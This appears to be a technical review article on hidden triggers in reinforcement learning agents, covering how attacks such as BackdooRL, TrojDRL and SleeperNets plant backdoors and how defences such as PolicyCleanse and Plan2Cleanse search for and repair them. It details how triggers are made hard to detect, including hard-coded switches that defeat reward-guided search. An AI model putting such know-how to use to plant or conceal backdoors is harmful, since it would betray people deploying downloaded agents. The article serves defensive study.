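# Discovering and removing triggers that degrade reinforcement learning agents

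## How a trigger can be hidden in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a single match, and the return is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode.

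A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy and that a particular input, the trigger, activates. An agent with a backdoor, called a Trojan agent, performs about as well as a clean agent in ordinary tests but fails when the trigger appears, for instance when its opponent makes a certain series of movements. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can still search for anything that makes the agent's return collapse. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by training a second agent to provoke the failure, and then retrains the first. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches with a planning algorithm and corrects the agent's actions while it runs. How well either method can work depends on what the attacker put into the agent.

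### Two agents in one game

Most of this work concerns agents that compete, and the usual model for that is a two-player Markov game. At step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which for two simulated wrestlers would include the position and speed of every joint. The target agent (the one under inspection) chooses an action $a_t$ while its opponent chooses an action $b_t$. A transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t)$, which may involve chance, then produces the next state, and the target agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t, b_t)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two current actions. The target agent's return over an episode of $H$ steps is

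$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, b_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, shrinks later rewards. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one.

The opponent's action $b_t$ appears in both the transition rule and the reward, so an attacker can influence the target agent through the opponent's actions. The opponent's movements change the state, which the target agent observes, but the opponent cannot rewrite those observations directly. Similarly, a hostile driver can steer into another car's camera view but cannot make a landmark disappear from it.

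If one player's policy is frozen, the game becomes an ordinary one-player problem for the other player. This matters for both attackers and inspectors because standard training methods then apply.

The games run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and most come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, each with its finish line behind the other. The first to arrive gets +1000 and the loser gets −1000. If neither arrives, both get −1000. You Shall Not Pass uses the same field, but a runner tries to reach the line while a blocker tries to stop it, so no tie is possible. In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round arena.

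The players have one of two bodies. The ant has four legs and eight joints, so each of its actions is a list of 8 numbers. The humanoid walks upright, and its actions are lists of 17 numbers. In Run to Goal, each observation has 122 numbers for the ant and 380 for the humanoid. Ants appear only in Run to Goal. Guo and colleagues also tried to build a Trojan ant for Sumo, but it mostly stood still, and the matches ran long and ended in ties.

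### A switch between winning and losing

In its simplest form a Trojan policy is two policies and a switch:

$$\pi_{\text{Trojan}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger has occurred,} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is a normal, competent policy and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is one that loses on purpose. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a switch from $\pi_{\text{win}}$ to $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ in a competitive agent and activate it using only the opponent's movements. Earlier attacks had to alter the victim's observations directly.

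An attacker who shipped the formula as written would soon be caught, because an explicit branch for losing would look suspicious to anyone who read the program. A backdoor is far harder to find in the weights of a neural network. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded games played by the two-part version and trained a single network to imitate them, a technique called behavioural cloning. Some recordings show ordinary play, while in others the opponent performs the trigger and the agent then plays badly. The recordings do not include the flag that marks the trigger as having occurred, so the network has to learn to detect the trigger from how the opponent's movements affect its observations.

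The network is recurrent (specifically, a long short-term memory network, or LSTM), so it carries an internal memory from one step to the next. It needs this memory because the opponent stops performing the trigger after a while and returns to normal play, and nothing on the field then shows that the trigger occurred. In their mathematical formulation, Chen and colleagues include the trigger's status in the state, which splits all states into normal and triggered ones and keeps the formula a function of the state alone. A recurrent agent stores that status inside the network, where someone watching the match cannot see it.

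The agent's memory of the trigger also fades, so the losing policy has to lose quickly. Wang and colleagues found that the memory lasts some hundreds of steps. Standing still often takes too long. In Run to Goal, for example, a motionless ant blocks the lane, and the opponent spends many steps getting around it. So they trained a policy to lose quickly and collect as little reward as possible, adapting a method from research on adversarial policies (opponents trained to beat an agent that has no backdoor). In Run to Goal with humanoids, this policy lost in 54 steps on average, against 110 for an agent that did nothing. In You Shall Not Pass the gain was small, 63 steps against 72. Losing quickly also makes the backdoor easier for an inspector to spot, because the return falls steeply.

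Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in each environment. The table shows the share of games that the Trojan agent won with and without the trigger, and the share that a clean agent won.

| Game | Trojan agent, trigger shown | Trojan agent, no trigger | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 23.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 9.9% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 17.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
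| Sumo, humanoids | 10.9% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

In three of the four games, a buyer who tested the Trojan agent against normal opponents would notice nothing wrong. In Sumo, the fourth game, its win rate was about seven percentage points lower than a clean agent's, even without the trigger.

In Run to Goal, the humanoid agent lost less often once triggered (20.8% of games, down from 52.2%), because 69.3% of the games ended with neither player crossing the line. Someone who counted only defeats would have concluded that the agent had improved. Its return still falls, however, because the original reward scheme gives a tie the same 1000-point penalty as a defeat.

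### Why the trigger is a sequence

Shorter triggers are harder to notice, but they worked less well in experiments by Wang and colleagues, even though a network with memory could in principle react to a single step. In Run to Goal with ants, the Trojan agent still won 40.9% of its games after a trigger of 5 steps, 16.5% after 30 and 5.0% after 100. With humanoids in You Shall Not Pass, its win rate fell from 27.8% at 5 steps to zero at 30.

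The choice of movement involves a similar compromise. The main trigger was standing still, which looks harmless to a human viewer but differs enough from normal play that ordinary opponents do not perform it by accident. Other movements, such as shifting to the left or bending the left arm, also worked. The opponent performed the trigger at the start of the match in every game except Sumo. In Sumo the trigger came later, because the match is a tie if an agent falls before the two have touched. An inspector therefore cannot assume that the trigger comes at the start of a match.

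Guo and colleagues give 25 steps as the default length of a BackdooRL trigger and used that length for most of their own tests. A sequence of 25 actions consists of 200 continuous numbers for the ant and 425 for the humanoid. The inspector also doesn't know the trigger's length, and even the attacker's own figure can mislead, since Guo and colleagues report that the most effective sequence for ants was 40 steps long. Trying sequences blindly might find one that works, but the space is so large that it helps to guide the search, and the return is the obvious measure to use.

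### Marks in the observation

An older kind of backdoor responds to something in the agent's observation, usually a small mark on an image. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors of this kind in agents that played six Atari games, including Pong and Breakout. Their trigger was a patch of 3×3 pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. In symbols, the altered image is

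$$\tilde{s} = (1-\lambda) \circ s + \lambda \circ \Delta,$$

where the mask $\lambda$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the colour of the patch, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. During training they stamped the patch on a small fraction of the frames and altered the rewards that went with them. For an attack that ties the patch to one chosen action, 20,000 frames out of 80 million were enough, or 0.025%.

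Kiourti and colleagues also require that a normally trained agent score about the same with or without the patch. Any definition of a backdoor should include this condition, because otherwise the patch might merely be exploiting a weakness that every agent of the type has.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) states the attacker's aims more formally. The agent should choose a fixed target action with high probability whenever the trigger is present, and its expected return should match that of a clean agent when the trigger is absent. The attack met both aims in six environments, including simulated driving, stock trading and video games. It does its damage by making the agent repeat one bad action at the wrong moments, so unlike BackdooRL, it doesn't require training a separate losing policy.

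The two kinds of attack also require different levels of access. According to Rathbun and colleagues' comparison, BackdooRL requires full control of the training process, so in practice the likely attacker is the agent's supplier. Their own attack and TrojDRL require only altering observations and rewards during training, which an intruder on the training machine could do.

A trigger can look like an ordinary part of the environment. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) uses a missing tile in Breakout's wall of bricks. Tiles go missing throughout the game, although its rules never produce that particular gap in normal play. A filter that looks for foreign objects on the screen would have difficulty detecting this trigger.

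Despite these differences, observation triggers fit the same model as sequences. Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a trigger of length one. The "opponent" is whoever controls the screen, and its action $b_t$ is the choice of whether and where to show a patch. The formula for the Trojan policy does not change, so one search method can cover both cases.

The equivalence is less exact when it comes to how long the effect lasts. A patch of length one causes one bad action, and a policy without memory returns to normal once the patch leaves its input. Kiourti and colleagues kept the patch on screen in every frame until the agent lost a life, which was their aim. A BackdooRL agent, by contrast, keeps failing after the trigger has gone.

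Chen and colleagues test the patch case on Pong and Breakout, using agents made with the SleeperNets method. They end each Pong episode at the first point, so scores range from −1 to 1, and cut Breakout episodes off after 550 steps.

The third test bed is a simulated mobile phone network, the closest of the three to something a company might run. O-RAN is an approach to building radio access networks that favours open, interoperable parts and leaves room for learned controllers. In the simulator, mobile-env, the target agent decides which base station each device connects to and how much power it gets. One malicious user device sends the controller a crafted sequence of signal measurements. These measurements are its actions in the Markov game, although the setting is not competitive. The attack succeeds when another, honest device loses its connection despite a stable signal.

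Chen and colleagues grade these Trojan controllers by how often the trigger makes them misbehave, from almost every time (highly responsive) to only rarely (minimally responsive). A minimally responsive controller is less useful to an attacker on any single attempt, but it is harder to find because an inspector may try the right sequence and see no misbehavior.

### Who is exposed

People who use policies trained by someone else are most at risk. Vyas and colleagues explain that smaller organisations often depend on larger ones because they lack the resources to train a good policy themselves. *PNAct* (2025), which deals with agents trained under safety constraints, describes how users usually either outsource the training or download a finished model from a third-party platform. Some users then fine-tune the downloaded model, which means training it further for their own purpose. Fine-tuning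 gives weak protection, as Wang and colleagues found when further training on ordinary games weakened their backdoor without removing it.

An agent from an honest supplier can also contain a trigger. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes attacks that need only a little data and write access to a trained policy's weights. In one of its scenarios, an attacker tampers with a leading policy and uploads the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where an organisation downloads it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) warns that other third-party components of a training pipeline, which developers tend to reuse unmodified, pose a similar risk. Firms that train their own agents can be exposed too, through a malicious employee or a doctored training environment.

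Concern about hidden triggers has grown as downloading pre-trained models has become common. *When the World Lies* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that predict how an environment will behave, identifies the supply of pre-trained models as one of the primary targets for attack.

The experiments described here show that the attack is feasible, but not that anyone has used it outside a laboratory, because researchers built the Trojan agents themselves. Guo and colleagues made 50 for each pairing of body and game, with 50 clean agents for comparison, and Chen and colleagues made ten for each of the ant, humanoid and radio tasks. The Hugging Face case in *TrojanTO* is hypothetical. The experiments also don't show how many policies in circulation have a backdoor, and a buyer whose agent keeps winning at the usual rate would have no reason to look for one.

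## What can be done with and without the agent's weights

An inspector who suspects that an agent has a trigger first has to find out what the supplier will provide, because that determines which searches and repairs are possible. Access is usually classed as white-box, where the inspector has the network's weights, or black-box, where the inspector can only run the policy. Choosing a method requires more detail than this, because some methods that work without the weights need a simulator, and others need an environment without a planted trigger.

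### Five kinds of access

Weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. An inspector who has them can retrain the policy and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Every repair that changes the policy itself requires the weights.

Internal activations are the outputs of individual neurons while the policy runs. Vyas and colleagues, who used a missing tile in Breakout as a trigger, look for backdoors in these activations. Anyone who has the weights can compute them. A supplier could also share logged activations while keeping the weights private, which would let an inspector look for a backdoor but not remove it by retraining the agent.

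A query gives the policy an observation and returns at least the chosen action. Some methods need more, such as the probability the policy assigns to every possible action. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares those probabilities with the agent's normal ones while it runs. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also needs the value network, a second network that estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. An agent can act without its value network, so a supplier may not ship it. Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest supplier could also ship a harmless value network in place of the original.

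A simulator imitates the agent's surroundings and lets the inspector choose what the opponent does. An environment known to be free of triggers supplies examples of how the agent behaves, or what it observes, when nobody is attacking it. People often confuse the two. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which protects controllers in mobile phone networks, collects its clean examples by running the controller in a trusted test cell before deployment. An inspector cannot rewind a test cell to try a different sequence, and a simulator from the agent's supplier may contain the trigger.

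The amount of clean experience required also varies widely. *ORAN-DEFEND* uses 2,048 clean observations by default and reports full recovery with only 8, but it assumes that the trigger changes the observation only in directions in which normal observations don't vary. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) doesn't make this assumption, and fits a statistical model of normal behaviour to 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, for a total of up to 4 million steps.

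### What each method needs

Chen and colleagues compare nine defences by the type of attack they address and by whether they need the policy's weights, fine-tuning or clean data. They give each method a single entry, although searching for a trigger and repairing the agent can require different access. The comparison also doesn't record whether a method needs a simulator, which Plan2Cleanse requires.

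The table below separates search from repair where a method does both. Besides PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, it covers two methods from the same comparison: BIRD and a defence that filters the agent's observations, from *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It also includes three newer methods.

| Method and task | Weights | Activations | Answer to a query | Simulator | Trigger-free environment |
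|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse, search | No | No | Action | Restarts from a fixed seed | No |
| PolicyCleanse, repair | Yes | No | Action | Resets to recorded states | Ordinary games for retraining |
| Plan2Cleanse, search | No | No | Action | Resets to chosen states | No |
| Plan2Cleanse, run-time correction | No | No | Action | Starts from the live state | No |
| BIRD, search | No | No | Action and value estimate | No | Yes |
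| BIRD, repair | Yes | Yes | Action | No | Yes |
| Provable Defense, run-time correction | No | No | Action | No | Yes |
| *ORAN-DEFEND*, run-time correction | No | No | Action | No | Yes |
| PolicyGuard, run-time detection | No | No | Action | No | Yes |
| BehaviorGuard, run-time detection and correction | No | No | Action probabilities | No | Yes |

PolicyCleanse's search doesn't need the target agent's parameters, according to Guo and colleagues, who freeze the agent, play against it and record its rewards. The search needs no clean data either. The repair needs both, because it retrains the network on corrected episodes mixed with 10,000 or more ordinary ones that the agent produces by playing against itself. Chen and colleagues' comparison lists PolicyCleanse as requiring the parameters but no clean data, which doesn't match either step.

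BIRD's search and repair similarly need different access to the agent. The search scores candidate triggers by the value network's output, without taking gradients through that network. The repair resets the neurons that the trigger activates most, then retrains the policy.

The entry for SHINE, a method that reconstructs a trigger and then retrains the policy, probably has the same fault. Chen and colleagues list it as requiring the parameters, but Guo and Huang ran its detection step with only observed states and actions, which had to cover the complete episode.

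An inspector without the weights can therefore still search for a trigger but cannot retrain the agent. The remaining options are to correct the agent's actions as it runs or to reject the agent. Sending the agent back for repair makes little sense if the supplier is the likely attacker.

### What black-box access still assumes

Chen and colleagues' black-box threat model gives the inspector more access than the term may suggest. The inspector can see the environment's states, the agent's actions and its rewards, and can try out candidate sequences in a simulator. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of robots, industrial controllers and communication networks increasingly maintain digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular real systems. This seems fair for a robot with a published physics model, but less so for an agent that trades in a market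 or negotiates with people, where nobody has a simulator of comparable quality.

Methods also differ in how much control over the simulator they need. The PolicyCleanse search only needs to restart a match from the same seed, so that every attempt begins in the same position. Its repair step looks for a better action at individual moments in a recorded failure, so the simulator must be able to start mid-match. Tree search, the planning method behind Plan2Cleanse, returns to the same position many times to compare different continuations.

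If a simulator cannot jump to a chosen state, the inspector can sometimes get there by replaying every earlier action from the start. This works only if the same actions always lead to the same state, and later states take more computation to examine.

The search also needs a signal that the agent has failed. This is usually the reward, but Chen and colleagues let the inspector use a rule instead, such as whether the humanoid has fallen or a phone has lost its connection. A buyer of a finished agent may not know the reward function that the supplier used in training, so such a rule may be the only signal available.

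Finally, the inspector needs enough queries. Chen and colleagues allow up to 1,000 episodes for each of 500 seeds, or up to half a million episodes to evaluate one agent thoroughly. A supplier who charges per query or limits the query rate could make such a search impractical without refusing access outright.

### Agents with a memory

Resetting the simulator leaves the agent's memory unchanged. The Trojan agents that Guo and colleagues tested have two LSTM layers of 128 neurons each. An LSTM keeps two numbers per neuron from one step to the next, so each agent's memory consists of 512 numbers. When an inspector rewinds a match to step 100, the wrestlers' joints return to their earlier positions, but these 512 numbers keep their current values.

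The simplest solution is an interface that can save and reload the agent's memory, which a supplier could offer without revealing the weights. Otherwise the inspector has to clear the memory and replay the recorded observations from the first 99 steps to the agent in order. This requires no simulation, but it uses queries. Chen and colleagues correct a single humanoid action by running 500 simulations of 4 steps each, or 2,000 steps in total. If the inspector had to rebuild the memory before each simulation, a correction at step 100 would take about 50,000 additional queries.

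Starting a simulated copy of the agent with an empty memory takes less computation but can give the wrong answer. If the opponent performed the trigger a few steps earlier, the real agent is about to fall, but the copy may keep running normally.

Chen and colleagues argue that a new search can start from any state in the middle of an episode, because their algorithms compute the agent's action from the current state alone. For a recurrent agent, this holds only if the state includes the agent's memory, which an inspector with black-box access may be unable to see or set. The PolicyCleanse search avoids this problem by playing every attempt from the beginning of the episode, so the agent builds up its memory normally.

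### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can also be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues claim that their method tolerates moderate inaccuracy because it simulates only a few steps ahead and compares the results. An error that affects all candidates equally does not change which one comes out best. The claim is plausible for their run-time correction of the ant and the humanoid, which looks four or five steps ahead. It is less convincing for Pong and Breakout, where the correction looks 20 steps ahead, and for their search for triggers in the ant agent, where the candidate sequences are 60 steps long and small errors can accumulate.

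Their experiments changed the rewards but not how the simulated bodies moved, so they provide little evidence about how well the search would work in a simulator that gets friction or radio interference wrong. One experiment added random noise to the rewards, and another removed all rewards except a final +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The search still found triggers at about the usual rate in both, and the noise caused no false positives in 100,000 episodes.

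A faulty simulator can produce a sequence that defeats the agent only in simulation. The inspector can catch this by trying the sequence on the real system, if that is safe. The simulator can also fail to reproduce a trigger that works in reality, which leaves the inspector with no sequence to test. Run-time correction adds another source of error because the simulator has to predict what the opponent will do next. Chen and colleagues use a default opponent policy for this, but a real attacker may not follow it.

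### The cost of searching blindly

The most basic search tries sequences at random. Suppose that a share $p$ of all candidate sequences activates the backdoor. A single try misses with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tries all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the inspector needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The inspector needs about 3,000 tries if one sequence in a thousand works, and about 3 million if one in a million does. If a trigger activates the backdoor on only one attempt in ten, the effective share is $p/10$ and the inspector needs ten times as many tries.

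Chen and colleagues' results for random search give a rough estimate of $p$. With up to 1,000 episodes per seed, random actions found a trigger on 58.6% of seeds for the ant and 3.0% for the humanoid. If every seed were equally difficult and each episode counted as one try, about one sequence in 1,100 would work for the ant and one in 33,000 for the humanoid. An inspector would then need roughly 3,400 tries for the ant and 98,000 for the humanoid to have a 95% chance of finding a trigger. These figures are approximate because seeds vary in difficulty, and an inspector who finds no trigger on one seed may do better to try another than to continue.

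In the radio network, random search succeeded on 1.3% to 2.0% of seeds. It did no worse against controllers that rarely respond to their trigger than against those that almost always do, although the arithmetic suggests it should have done worse. With so few successes, the differences between the groups may be due to chance.

### When rewards can guide the search

A search can improve on these odds if partly correct sequences already lower the agent's return somewhat. A trigger of 25 steps with 10 possible actions at each step has $10^{25}$ possible sequences, far too many to try. But if each correct action lowered the return a little, the inspector could find the correct actions one step at a time, in at most 250 tries.

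Reward seems to give a search some guidance toward the triggers of trained backdoors. On the humanoid, with the same limit of 1,000 episodes, Chen and colleagues found triggers on 3.0% of seeds with random search, 60.9% with PolicyCleanse and 99.7% with their own method, Plan2Cleanse. On the ant, PolicyCleanse succeeded on 59.5% of seeds, about the same as random search, while Plan2Cleanse succeeded on 94.6%. Following the reward therefore does not automatically help, and a comparison that leaves out random search can make a method look better than it is.

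If a partly correct trigger sequence has no effect, the reward no longer guides the search. Guo and Huang tested a similar case. They left the victim's network unchanged and attached a separate losing policy. An ordinary "if" statement switches to that policy when the trigger appears, and an inspector with black-box access cannot see the statement.

The PolicyGuard paper scored each defence by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. PolicyCleanse averaged 0.718 against ordinary BackdooRL agents and 0.503 against the hard-coded ones. Junfeng Guo is the first author of both PolicyCleanse and PolicyGuard, so these results can't be put down to a rival group running the older method badly. However, the test required PolicyCleanse to judge individual steps, and it was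 originally meant to judge whole agents.

Guo and Huang attribute the failure to the hard-coded backdoor bypassing the network's learned parameters. This can't be the full explanation, because the PolicyCleanse search never uses those parameters. More likely, a trained network learns the trigger only approximately and so reacts to approximate matches, while an "if" statement can require an exact one. In several games, the pseudo-triggers that Guo and colleagues found (sequences found by search that make the agent fail) worked even though they only resembled the attacker's trigger. In Sumo, even the moves of an untrained search policy could set off the backdoor. Cryptographic constructions take exact matching further and can leave an efficient search with no signal to guide it.

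Guidance can also fail because the reward measures the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues warn that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active, and they designed their method to work without rewards. For example, an agent could reach its destination on time but leak information on the way. The inspector must anticipate the leak to add a rule that penalises it.

### Audits and safeguards

Chen and colleagues distinguish an audit before release from a safeguard that works while the agent is in use. In an audit, the inspector controls the opponent, can start from many different positions and has hours or days to work. On one consumer graphics card, Guo and colleagues' search generally found a first pseudo-trigger within 1,000 rounds of training, which took 138 minutes for the ant and 154 for the humanoid. Their repair took about another two hours. A firm could run both the search and the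 repair on every agent it buys.

A safeguard has to work from the current situation, against an opponent that someone else controls, before the agent's next action is due. For the radio controller, Chen and colleagues needed about 50 simulated steps per correction, which took 26.1 milliseconds on average. They describe this as well within the limits of 10 milliseconds to 1 second for near-real-time control in such networks. It is fast enough for a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds but too slow for one that acts every 10 milliseconds.

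A humanoid correction takes 2,000 simulated steps, 40 times as many. At the same speed per step, it would take about a second, which is too long if the humanoid is already falling. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two simulators run at different speeds, but a safeguard that works when the game can be paused may be useless on a physical robot.

The Plan2Cleanse safeguard also depends on an earlier audit. It intervenes when the opponent's action resembles part of a trigger that the search already found, so it does not protect against triggers the search missed. Monitors that compare the agent with its own normal behaviour do not have this limitation, but they have to produce a result at every step. SHINE cannot be used for such monitoring because it needs the complete episode.

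False alarms are a bigger problem for such monitors than for an audit, where the inspector has time to check each finding. In a test on Pong, PolicyGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps, which would mean about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode. If each alarm set off a correction like the one Chen and colleagues use in Pong, which takes 1,000 simulated steps, the safeguard would simulate about 20,000 steps in an episode with no attack.

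## Deciding what counts as a trigger

A search for triggers involves thousands of matches, and the target agent will do badly in some of them by chance. The inspector therefore needs a failure rule, a fixed test of whether a sequence made the agent fail, before the search starts. Without one, the worst match in a thousand will always look suspicious, and the inspector could set the threshold after seeing the results so that this match counts as a failure, or so that it doesn't if they wanted to approve the agent.

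The failure rule also steers the search towards particular sequences. PolicyCleanse (Guo et al.) gives the searching opponent 1,000 points if its actions meet the rule and deducts 1,000 if they don't.

A lost match isn't enough to identify a trigger, because any strong opponent lowers the agent's return by playing well. Guo and colleagues therefore make the opponent stand still after its last candidate action and measure the agent's reward over the next 50 steps, so the opponent's skill alone can't explain continued failure.

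### Named events and unusual returns

For the humanoid, both PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for a specific event, a fall. Chen and colleagues detect a fall by a sudden drop in the height of the body's centre of mass. In the radio network, the event is an honest device losing its connection. The ant is harder to knock over, so both methods instead check whether its return is unusually low.

A named event, such as a fall, is easy to check for and doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, but the inspector has to think of it in advance. If a backdoor made the humanoid stop and wait, the humanoid would lose the race without falling, and a check for falls would miss the backdoor. A rule based on the return would catch it, but that rule needs a standard for what counts as an unusually low return.

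Chen and colleagues' rule for Atari games is so loose that a clean agent can satisfy it. They divide each frame into 49 cells and paint over one cell at a time. If exactly one cell changes the agent's action when painted over, that cell gets a vote. They accept a trigger if one cell gets more votes than any other. On a clean agent, 18 of 1,000 frames produced a vote and the leading cell got 9 of them, which satisfies the rule unless the other 9 all went to one other cell.

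Chen and colleagues still count this agent as clean, because 9 votes are not more than half of 18 and come to less than 1% of all frames. Their stated rule includes neither cut-off. The 1% cut-off also leaves little margin, since the correct cell on one Trojan agent got only 14 votes from 1,000 frames, or 1.4%.

### The threshold for the ant

For the ant, both methods use the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. The inspector records the agent's return in 500 reference runs and reverses the sign, so that a high number means a bad result. The MAD is the median distance between these 500 numbers and their own median. The threshold is

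$$T = \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

and a sequence counts as a trigger if the agent's negated return rises above $T$.

Suppose the median is −200, meaning the agent typically earns 200 points, and the MAD is 50. The threshold is then $-200 + 4 \times 1.4826 \times 50 \approx 96.5$, so a sequence counts as a trigger only if the agent's return falls from its usual 200 to below −96.5.

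The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation if the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the threshold lies four standard deviations above the median. The threshold uses the median and the MAD because a few extreme runs would distort the mean and standard deviation, and a reference run might contain the trigger by accident. In the example, one run at +1,000 among the 500 would raise a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation from about 96.5 to 168, but would hardly change the median and the MAD.

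An equivalent test subtracts the median from a run's negated return, divides the result by 1.4826 × MAD and checks whether this "anomaly index" is above 4. Chen and colleagues' description compares the index with $T$ instead. In the example, a run would then have to be more than 96 standard deviations from the median to be flagged. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, but it could mislead anyone who reimplements the method.

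The formula also fails if most reference runs have the same result. Suppose the only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent wins 70% of its reference runs. The MAD is then zero and the threshold equals the score for a win, so the formula counts every loss as a trigger.

Guo and colleagues take their reference runs from matches against an opponent that does nothing, so they test whether the agent does worse than it would if left alone. This suits their procedure, because the opponent also stands still while they measure the reward. But standing still was the main trigger in the original BackdooRL attack. Against an agent with that trigger, the reference runs would be failures, and the threshold could be too high for any sequence to reach. Guo and colleagues gave each of their Trojan agents different random trigger actions, so they were unlikely to see this problem in their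 experiments.

Chen and colleagues use random action sequences as the reference, so they test whether a particular sequence does more harm than arbitrary movement, which is closer to what "trigger" means. Random movement can also get in the agent's way, which probably makes the returns more varied and the threshold higher, although a motionless ant can block the lane too.

### False alarms and replay

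Under a normal distribution, about 3.2 in 100,000 harmless runs lie more than four standard deviations above the median. An inspector can therefore expect about 0.03 false alarms from 1,000 candidate sequences and about 16 from 500,000, the most that Chen and colleagues' evaluation allows for one agent.

Real returns could produce many more false alarms. An agent loses 1,000 points when it is defeated in Run to Goal, so its returns may form two clusters instead of a bell curve. If a clean agent lost one in 100 harmless runs, those defeats would barely affect the median or the MAD, but testing 1,000 candidates would give about 10 false alarms. Chen and colleagues found no false alarms in 100,000 episodes with noisy rewards, which is reassuring about their own games. But this only rules out rates above about 3 in 100,000 (with 95% confidence), so 500,000 episodes could still produce 15 false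 alarms.

The usual remedy is to replay each candidate in fresh runs, as Chen and colleagues do before accepting one. A false alarm that is pure luck is very unlikely to happen twice. One independent replay would reduce the expected number of false alarms among 500,000 candidates from 16 to about 0.0005.

The replay must be independent of the original run. If the inspector reuses the same seed (the number that fixes an environment's random choices, including the starting positions) and the agent makes no random choices, the replay will exactly repeat even a failure that happened by chance. Guo and colleagues also note that the starting position can affect whether a backdoor activates. An inspector should therefore repeat the sequence from the same position with new random events, then from other positions to see how widely it works.

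Replay can also discard real triggers. If a radio controller responds to its trigger on one attempt in ten, a single replay will miss the trigger 90% of the time. Replaying the candidate 100 times and counting the controller's failures is better. Ten failures would be strong evidence of a trigger, because 100 harmless runs would produce only about 0.003 failures on average under the normal distribution.

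Replaying a suspected trigger can't rule out a real weakness that nobody planted. To find out how common such weaknesses are, the inspector has to run the same search on clean agents. Guo and colleagues did this with 50 clean agents for each game and found no triggers. Chen and colleagues also found none in clean agents in any of their environments. Finding no triggers in 50 clean agents means, with 95% confidence, that the search would wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of similar agents.

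Chen and colleagues also report a detection rate of zero for a "normal agent", which is a Trojan agent playing without its trigger. This shows that the Trojan agent doesn't fail spontaneously, but it doesn't test whether the search would find something on a clean agent.

### What the detection rate leaves out

Both papers summarise their searches with the trigger detection success rate (TDSR), which Guo and colleagues introduced. The inspector runs a separate search on each of $K$ seeds, and

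$$\text{TDSR} = \frac{\text{number of seeds on which the search finds a valid trigger}}{K}.$$

Both papers use 500 seeds, so a TDSR of 0.6 means the search succeeded on 300 of them, not that the method catches 60% of Trojan agents. Guo and colleagues classify an agent as infected if the search succeeds on even one seed, so a search with a low TDSR can still detect an infected agent. For example, if the TDSR is 0.116, 25 independent seeds give a 95% chance of at least one success.

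False alarms accumulate in the same way. With 1,000 candidates per seed and normally distributed returns, about 3% of seeds would produce a false alarm if the inspector skipped the replay. Over 25 seeds, the chance of wrongly flagging a clean agent would be about 55%. A TDSR therefore means little unless the same rate is reported for clean agents.

The TDSR also doesn't measure how often a sequence works when repeated, how much damage it does or whether it resembles the attacker's trigger. Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the TDSR depends on the search budget, the agents and the failure rule. For PolicyCleanse on the ant, for example, Guo and colleagues report a TDSR of at least 11.6% within 2,000 training rounds, while Chen and colleagues report 59.5% with 1,000 episodes.

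### Clean agents that fail

The methods described so far treat a repeatable failure as a sign of a backdoor. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that agents without a backdoor can fail in much the same way. They took agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained for these simulated games for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. They froze each agent and trained a new opponent for 20 million steps to beat it, without access to the agent's weights. The PolicyCleanse search works on the same principle.

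In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker won 47% of matches against the runner, while the new opponent won 86%. The new opponent lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. Under the fall rule for humanoids, the opponent's behavior would count as a trigger.

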